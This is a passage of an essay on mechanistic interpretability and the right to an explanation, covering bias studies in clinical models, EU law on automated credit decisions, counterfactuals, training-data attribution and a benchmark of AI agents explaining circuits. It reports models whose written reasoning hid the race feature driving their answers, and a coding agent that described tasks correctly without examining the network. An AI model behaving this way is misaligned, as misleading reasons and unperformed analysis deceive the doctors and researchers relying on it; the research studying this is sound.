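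The researchers strengthened this feature while each model judged whether a patient was likely to become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model changed its answer from no to yes and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication.

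A doctor who asked these models for their reasons would therefore have got a misleading answer, and researchers discovered this by changing an internal feature. But they strengthened the feature artificially, so the 51-point effect does not measure bias in ordinary use. The feature also responds to drugs and prison, so strengthening it may convey more to the model than race.

Finding the feature also did not lead to a reliable fix. When the researchers asked the smaller model to invent cases of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this share to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. Switching off features worked less well on more realistic tasks, which required the models to reason about patient notes.

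A doctor would also need somebody to explain what the features mean. A public database labelled one of them "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" because, in general text, it responds to discussion of replacing parts. In hospital notes, it often responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace had to generate new labels from clinical text to make the features useful there.

Neither of these clinical studies traced a full circuit or tested its findings on doctors. They show that internal evidence can be relevant to a doctor's question, but not that doctors would make better decisions if they had it.

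### What an applicant can demand

The information a refused applicant wants may differ from what the bank has to tell them. In the European Union, the main rules are in the GDPR and the newer AI Act.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so Article 22 can apply even when a loan officer takes the final decision.

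Article 15(1)(h) contains the disputed right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and also covers the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The Court clarified this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit was not good enough.

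The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

The Court's example describes f, the system's own mapping, for data close to one person's. That answers a what-question, even though "procedure and principles" sounds like the answer to a how-question. The example is therefore closer to Zhou and Danks's view of what affected people need than to Zednik's.

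A circuit diagram would probably fail the Court's test for the same reason as a formula. Circuit studies may still help meet the requirement to describe what was actually done, because a simple explanation can be false. If the bank tells an applicant that their address counted only as a sign of property values, someone may have to look inside the network to check.

The judgment also weakens Zednik's argument that applicants have no claim to know about processes the provider owns. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

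Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk systems, including those for assessing credit. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies to decisions that are not fully automated. The bank would have to explain, for instance, whether the score alone determined the decision or the loan officer also considered a letter from the applicant's employer. Nobody could learn this from the network alone, because it depends on the bank's procedure.

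It is uncertain whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 yet. Its original starting date was 2 August 2026, but a bank could argue that a right concerning high-risk systems cannot apply until the postponed rules on those systems do. The applicant could reply that Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those rules.

### A circuit or a counterfactual?

The Court suggested a kind of answer that is close to a counterfactual explanation. For an applicant with data x, a counterfactual explanation is another set of data, x′, that is as similar as possible to x but gets a different decision.

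Suppose a very simple system calculates

RISK = 1.094 − income/60,000 + debt/50,000

and the bank lends if the result is 0.7 or less. An applicant with an income of 24,000 and debts of 5,000 scores 1.094 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.794, and the bank refuses the loan. It would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned 5,640 more. It would also have done so if they had owed 4,700 less. Both statements are true, and which change is smaller depends on how one compares a unit of income with a unit of debt. The applicant may care more about which one they can manage.

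A neural network has no such convenient formula, but the bank can search for counterfactuals by running altered applications through it, without interpreting its weights. For an applicant who wants to apply again in six months, a counterfactual is better than a circuit because it gives them a target. The bank should also tell them that it may have retrained the network by then.

A counterfactual is less useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination. If the network infers birthplace from the address, the bank can change the address and see whether the score falls, but a new address also changes local property prices and everything else the network associates with the area. A change in the score would not show which association mattered.

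A circuit study might separate them. If researchers found an internal state that represented "born abroad", they could change that state, keep the application the same, and see whether the score moved. This would be a counterfactual about an intermediate step instead of an input. Ahsan and colleagues did something similar when they made a model treat the same notes as those of a man or a woman. The method depends on finding a state that represents nothing else, which can be hard, as with the race feature that also responded to cocaine. Different analysts might also give the applicant different accounts, as happened in the experiment with statements for affected people.

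Both kinds of explanation can lead people to conclusions that the evidence does not support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI's decision on a higher credit card limit. The explanations included a list of important inputs, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how this applicant's score would change if one input varied. Participants generally understood what each explanation stated, but when they needed information it did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, some treated the shape of the curve as a measure of the input's importance.

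Giving people more explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. The researchers then built a chatbot that first explains why the current explanation does not support the user's conclusion, and then supplies one that answers the question. In an online study with 316 people, this made participants better at recognising unsupported conclusions from the list of inputs and from the curve. (The online study did not include counterfactuals.)

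An explanation based on a circuit would need the same care. An applicant who reads "the network placed you in a category for people with unstable incomes" might decide to change jobs. But the sentence describes a step in the calculation, and does not show whether a new job would move the applicant out of the category or how much the score would fall. The bank would have to add a counterfactual to make the explanation safe to act on.

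### Whose data made the difference?

Zednik mentions in a footnote that Marr's cash register has no data-subjects. It wasn't trained on anyone's data, whereas the bank's network was trained on the records of thousands of earlier customers, any of whom might ask what their record contributed.

People who use a system or are judged by it could not learn from a circuit which training records shaped it. Training adjusts the same weights repeatedly in response to many records, and the finished weights do not show which records changed them. Researchers might find a feature for "low income and young" and show exactly how it raises the score, but many different sets of borrowers could have produced that feature.

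Training-data attribution addresses the customer's question directly. In its simplest form, it compares two versions of the system:

contribution of a record = score with the record in the training data − score without it

Four of the five earlier borrowers who closely resembled the applicant defaulted. As a simple example, suppose a system without a neural network reports the share of similar borrowers who defaulted, which gives a score of 4/5, or 0.80. If the bank deletes one of the defaulters, the score becomes 3/4, or 0.75, so that person's record contributed 0.05. If it instead deletes the borrower who repaid, the score becomes 4/4, or 1.00, so that record contributed −0.20. The record of the borrower who repaid therefore had the largest influence, and it favoured the applicant.

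With a neural network, the bank would have to retrain several times to get a reliable second score, because two runs on identical data can give slightly different results. Researchers therefore often use methods such as influence functions, which use the trained network to estimate how its weights, and so its score, would shift if one record counted for slightly less. This takes much less computation than retraining for every customer, but the estimate can be poor for large networks.

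A single customer's record among 100,000 will usually have made almost no difference. Attribution is more informative about groups. For example, the bank could remove all the records from one branch and find out whether an unusual run of defaults there had raised the scores of everyone in the same postcode. It would have to report the results carefully, because telling applicants which customers' records counted most against them would reveal other people's finances.

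Data-subjects may also want to know which personal information the bank holds. The bank should answer that from its files, not its network. Research on explanation has focused less on such questions than on models' predictions. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, reviewed earlier surveys and found that most concentrate on a model's predictions and only a few cover its data.

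### Unanswerable or merely untried?

Some of these questions can't be answered by any circuit study, while others could be but haven't yet had a suitable one. Imagining two banks that run exact copies of the same network often helps to tell them apart. If the right answer to a question could differ between the banks, nobody can find it by studying the network alone.

Two banks could score loan applicants with identical networks and still differ in ways that a circuit study would not reveal. Low earners might usually repay their loans in one bank's town and usually default in the other's, so the scores would reflect a real pattern in only one town. The law might allow one bank to use an applicant's address and forbid the other to do so. Loan officers might overrule the score every day at one bank and never at the other. Two training runs could even, in principle, end with the same weights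 although only one included a particular customer's record. To find these differences, someone has to examine the borrowers, the law, the loan officers' decisions or the training data.

Other answers would have to be the same at both banks. Once researchers have established that an internal state stands for "born abroad", a given application must activate that state in both copies or in neither, and the state must change the score by the same amount in each. An applicant or a loan officer could find this information useful, and a circuit study is a reasonable way to look for it.

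An experiment could test whether the answer would help them in practice. Researchers could adapt the design of Spillner and colleagues by giving loan officers a set of scores, some of which depend on a forbidden category. Half would see a plain warning whenever the circuit showed that the category had affected the score, and the other half would see only the score. If the officers who saw warnings rejected more of the scores that depended on the category, without rejecting more of the others, a circuit study would have improved decisions by people who never saw the circuit.

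## Can specialists turn a circuit into an answer for someone else?

A loan officer who acts on such a warning relies on specialists who studied the circuit and decided what to tell the officer. Defenders of circuit studies can make the same point about applicants and regulators. None of these people has to read a circuit, as long as a specialist uses it to work out the answer they need.

Many researchers in the field already see their job this way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate explanations for theorists from explanations for non-specialists. They say that mechanistic interpretability mainly aims at scientific understanding, which researchers build by combining experiments, testing hypotheses and refining theories. If so, a circuit study doesn't have to be understandable to an applicant. But somebody still has to turn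 the theorist's explanation into one that answers the applicant's question.

### The case for understanding the whole system

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that research should not start from particular audiences. They describe most explainable AI as a "divide-and-conquer strategy", in which researchers develop many methods and match each one to a context. They accept that this often works. For example, LIME can help people judge which of two classifiers is better, and a counterfactual can show an applicant what to change. But they argue that even together, these separate answers don't explain how the system works, so nobody can use them to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

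Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows that it affected the answer, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to written words. Anyone who knew about these neurons could predict that labels would mislead CLIP. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport used a system with a similar weakness to scan for weapons. Because nobody can test such a system on every possible image, they think making it safe also requires knowing how its components work together.

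The example gives a convincing reason to look inside the network, since the neurons suggest a test that few people would otherwise have thought of. It doesn't show that researchers have to understand the whole system, because one group of neurons was enough to predict the mistake with the apple. Kästner and Crook's main case study, the curve detectors in InceptionV1, doesn't show this either. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters in five early layers, and its discoverers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. That is an achievement, but it is far from what Kästner and Crook call a holistic explanation, which would cover the model's entire functional structure.

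In reply to the worry about scale, they say that researchers look for patterns rather than individual parameters, that the same patterns often recur, and that findings may carry over from one model to another. They admit that the work takes a lot of resources and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high, and they expect it to complement the piecemeal methods rather than replace them.

If the aim is safety, specialists' understanding of a circuit can help people without being explained to them. Passengers benefit from a better scanner even if nobody tells them how it works. But when an applicant asks why they were refused, an engineer's understanding of the network doesn't by itself give them an answer.

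### What translation involves

To turn a circuit into an answer for someone else, a specialist has to name the circuit's internal states, link them to features of the environment, and work out which contrast the person is asking about. Any of these steps can add something false or lose something important.

The benchmark in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) includes a very small network that labels each word of a message as spam or not spam. Given "Hi", "offer" and "free", it returns "not spam", "spam" and "spam". One MLP block detects spam by checking each word against a list of spam keywords. Suppose a mail service used this network to block messages, and a sender asked why the service had blocked hers.

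Somebody has to interpret the block's activity to name what it does. Williams and colleagues recommend distinguishing the vehicle of a representation, the activity inside the network, from its content, the thing outside the network that the activity stands for. Researchers often use "feature" for both. In this case, the activity was high and steady, with a few neurons dominating. From this, an AI agent in the benchmark guessed that the block combines information from earlier words to detect spam patterns that depend on position.

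The evidence did not support the claim about earlier words. A sender who believed it might rearrange her sentence and find the message rejected again. The agent planned to interfere with the block wherever a spam word occurred, replace one neuron's activity with its average, and see whether performance dropped. This test would not have exposed the mistake, because performance could drop whether or not the block used earlier words. A better test would keep "free" in place and change the words before it.

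Sometimes there is no word for what a state represents. Kästner and Crook expect researchers to invent concepts where they lack them, as biologists do. *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* goes further and proposes teaching people new concepts drawn from the AI's representations. An engineer or a court might have time to learn them, but someone asking why one email was blocked probably would not.

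Even the correct name can mislead at the next step, when the specialist links the state to the environment. "Spam keyword detector" suggests that the listed words really are signs of spam, but the circuit shows only that the network treats them that way. The benchmark's network got its list from a short program, not from real mail. With a real filter, the specialist would have to count how often "free" occurs in spam and in legitimate messages, both in the mail the filter learned from and in the mail it now receives. If the sender works for a charity that offers free meals, the useful answer might be that the filter learned from very little charity mail, which the specialist could not discover from the circuit.

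The remaining step is for the specialist to find out what the sender is comparing her case with. If she wants to know why the network labelled "free" as spam when it accepted "Hi", the specialist can answer with the keyword list. But she may be asking why the service blocked her message when a colleague's message, which also contained "free", got through. Telling her that her message contained "free" would then be true but wouldn't answer her question, since the network should label the word the same way in both messages. Perhaps the service ignores the labels on mail from known contacts.

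A circuit study may also have divided the network into parts that suit someone else's question. Williams and colleagues deny that there is a single correct way to break a network into parts, just as biologists may study a cell, an organ or a whole animal depending on what they want to know. An engineer who wants to make the filter faster can treat the keyword list as one component, but the sender needs to know which words are on it. The specialist may therefore have to go back to the network for details that the original researchers had no reason to record.

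### Can an AI agent do the naming?

All this takes skilled work, and Khan and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do part of it. Their benchmark contains 84 circuits with 163 components, all labelled by the researchers. The circuits perform small tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. They come from networks trained to follow known programs, so the researchers could check what each component does.

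The agents received the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, an agent observed its activity, proposed a role, and designed and ran an experiment to test it. If the proposal failed, the agent could try again, up to three times in all. It then chose one of five general role tags, described what the component did in this task, and described the whole task.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
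|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Attempts to run code that succeeded | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores look better than they are because 72 of the 163 components have the same tag, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions matter more for translation, and even the best agents scored below 0.6 on them. Two language models graded each description, and the lower grade counted. Human raters who checked a sample largely agreed with the grades.

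The three commercial models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, but they had trouble testing those proposals. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest experiments, though nearly half its attempts to run code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments were less likely to test the whole claim.

Khan and colleagues also tested the three commercial models on ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses or appears to use to add three numbers. Claude described eight correctly, GPT-5.4 six, and Gemini one. Gemini often misidentified signals that merely accompanied the right answer as causes of it. Gemini had been the most successful at describing the benchmark tasks, so choosing an agent on that basis would have meant choosing the one that did worst on this more realistic model.

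A further comparison is more worrying for people who would have to rely on an agent's word. The researchers gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without telling it how to proceed. It described the tasks correctly as often as the structured agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. It only observed the network in 12, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct description of the task answers the what-question, so it is poor evidence that the agent knows how the network does the task.

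Most of these circuits have only one or two components, and the agents did not have to find them or explain them to a layperson. Newer models may also run the experiments more reliably. For now, Khan and colleagues see the agents as assistants to human researchers, and want incomplete or failed experiments to stay visible so a person can review them.

### Who passes on the answer?

Once a competent specialist, human or otherwise, has worked out what a circuit does, one way to make that knowledge useful to others is to have an expert witness explain it in court. The court does not have to follow every step, and the witness can answer follow-up questions that nobody foresaw. But the network stays opaque, in Zednik's sense, to everyone else. The court also has to judge whether to believe the witness, which is hard if only the bank's own staff have been able to examine the network.

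Another option is to write a separate explanation for each audience. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, presents an argument by Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and the post's author that researchers should design and evaluate an explanation for a specific purpose. An explanation for applicants would then be good if it helped them get a better result next time, and one for engineers if it helped them find faults. This makes success measurable, but the bank could give an applicant and a regulator inconsistent explanations, and neither would notice because each would see only one.

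*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a shared record instead. It points out that a developer and a regulator can read the same chart carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers usually judge such a chart by how well it represents the model, but a chart that represents the model well may not answer the question someone has asked. The record is "hospitable" to several legitimate questions about a case. It gives each one a marked answer drawn from the same decision and shows where the answers differ instead of merging them into one verdict.

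For a refused loan, part of such a record might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Question | Answer | How the bank found out |
|---|---|---|
| What would have changed the result? | An income 6,000 higher, with everything else the same | It ran altered applications through the network |
| Which regularity does the score track? | Borrowers of this age with similar incomes often defaulted | It compared the scores with its records |
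| How did the network reach the score? | It combined address and date of birth into a category that raised the score | It commissioned a circuit study, but a second analyst did not find the category |

A short summary for the applicant would probably mention only income, because the applicant might be able to change it. A regulator who suspects that the network infers birthplace needs to see the entry about the address and know that the analysts disagreed. With all the answers on one page, either reader can see that income is only part of the explanation.

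A shared record seems better than separate explanations when people have competing interests, as a bank and its applicants do. But the record is longer, someone has to decide which questions to include, and the bank still writes the answers. A specialist also has to translate the circuit before anyone can fill in the record's last row.

### How much can an explanation leave out?

Any answer short enough for an applicant will leave out most of the circuit and may describe the rest inaccurately. Critics of LIME say its approximate formulas can only rationalise the network's decisions. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that scientists routinely learn from false models.

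One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. The model behind it assumes that the molecules never interact. Another example concerns vampire bats, which feed other bats that have failed to find a meal. The model biologists use to explain how this behavior could have evolved has an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both models are wrong about these details, but they help people see a real pattern that the details would obscure.

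Fleisher thinks a deliberate simplification can make the model easy enough to follow, signal that some factors hardly matter, and direct attention to the pattern people care about. LIME's formulas can do all of this for a network's decisions. He also requires a simplification to predict the system's behaviour well enough. He acknowledges that LIME and a rival method, SHAP, may pick out different factors as the most important in the same decision.

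This is also a good defence of simplifying a circuit. It is fine to tell the sender that the filter blocked her message because of the word "free", without mentioning the neurons. But people who use the gas law competently know that molecules interact, so they recognise the assumption as a simplification. An applicant who reads that their address had no influence cannot tell whether this is literally true or true only for small changes to their application.

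In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) address this problem by requiring the provider to state what people may conclude from an explanation. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and tells her to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that saving more could not hurt. With a complicated network, either assumption may be false.

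An explanation card would tell her. To make one, the bank looks for a range of values around the suggested application within which the system always grants the loan. If it finds one, the advice is stable, and the card describes the range in ordinary language. The researchers prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about the system if the advice is unstable and the same change would not work for similar applicants either.

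They made a card for a simple system trained on German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks, and adds that any larger amount will also work, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It also warns that a change in job or number of dependants might alter the decision.

They also made a card for doctors, based on SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs:

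prediction = average prediction + contribution of age + contribution of blood pressure + …

A doctor might see that the contribution of age is higher for older patients and conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. In one example, the prediction fell instead, because changing the patient's age can also change the contributions of other inputs. The card therefore shows upper and lower limits for how much the prediction changes. If these are far apart, the doctor knows not to draw that conclusion from the chart.

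Neither card required a circuit study. But specialists could use the same format for a circuit, and say which inputs they tested their account on and what it does not show. On the sender's card, they might write that the filter reacts to "free" wherever it appears in a message, and that removing the word may not be enough if the message also contains "offer".

### When is it enough that an expert knows?

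Kästner and Crook observe that lay people often trust a technology because they believe "someone, somewhere" understands it deeply. Whether that expert's knowledge is enough depends on what lay people are owed.

An airport owes its passengers a scanner that works. If specialists understand the scanner well enough to find and fix its weaknesses, the airport can meet this duty without explaining anything to the passengers. But it matters that the specialists exist and are free to report bad news, because passengers may be trusting an expert who has never examined the scanner, or who works for the company that sells it.

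Fleisher gives two conditions for meeting a duty to explain a decision to someone, apart from whatever the law requires: the reasons have to be true, and the person has to be in a position to understand them. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was too low. The bank has failed the applicant if something else drove the decision, or if the explanation is true but the applicant has no chance of understanding it. On this view, employing an engineer who understands the circuit helps the bank meet its duty only if the engineer's knowledge leads to a true explanation that the applicant can use.

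An applicant who wants to challenge a bank's refusal could let an expert handle the technical details, as people already let lawyers handle legal ones. The applicant would still need to know enough to decide whether to go ahead. The expert should be able to examine the network directly, should pursue the applicant's question rather than an easier one, and should be accountable to the applicant or the court, not the bank. A report that the bank's own specialist writes and the applicant never sees does not meet the duty to explain, however good it is.

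Sometimes the expert will have to report that several accounts of the network fit the evidence equally well, or that a clear account shows no good reason for the refusal. Fleisher counts the second finding as a benefit of this work, because it can help people whom a system has treated unjustly get the decision changed.
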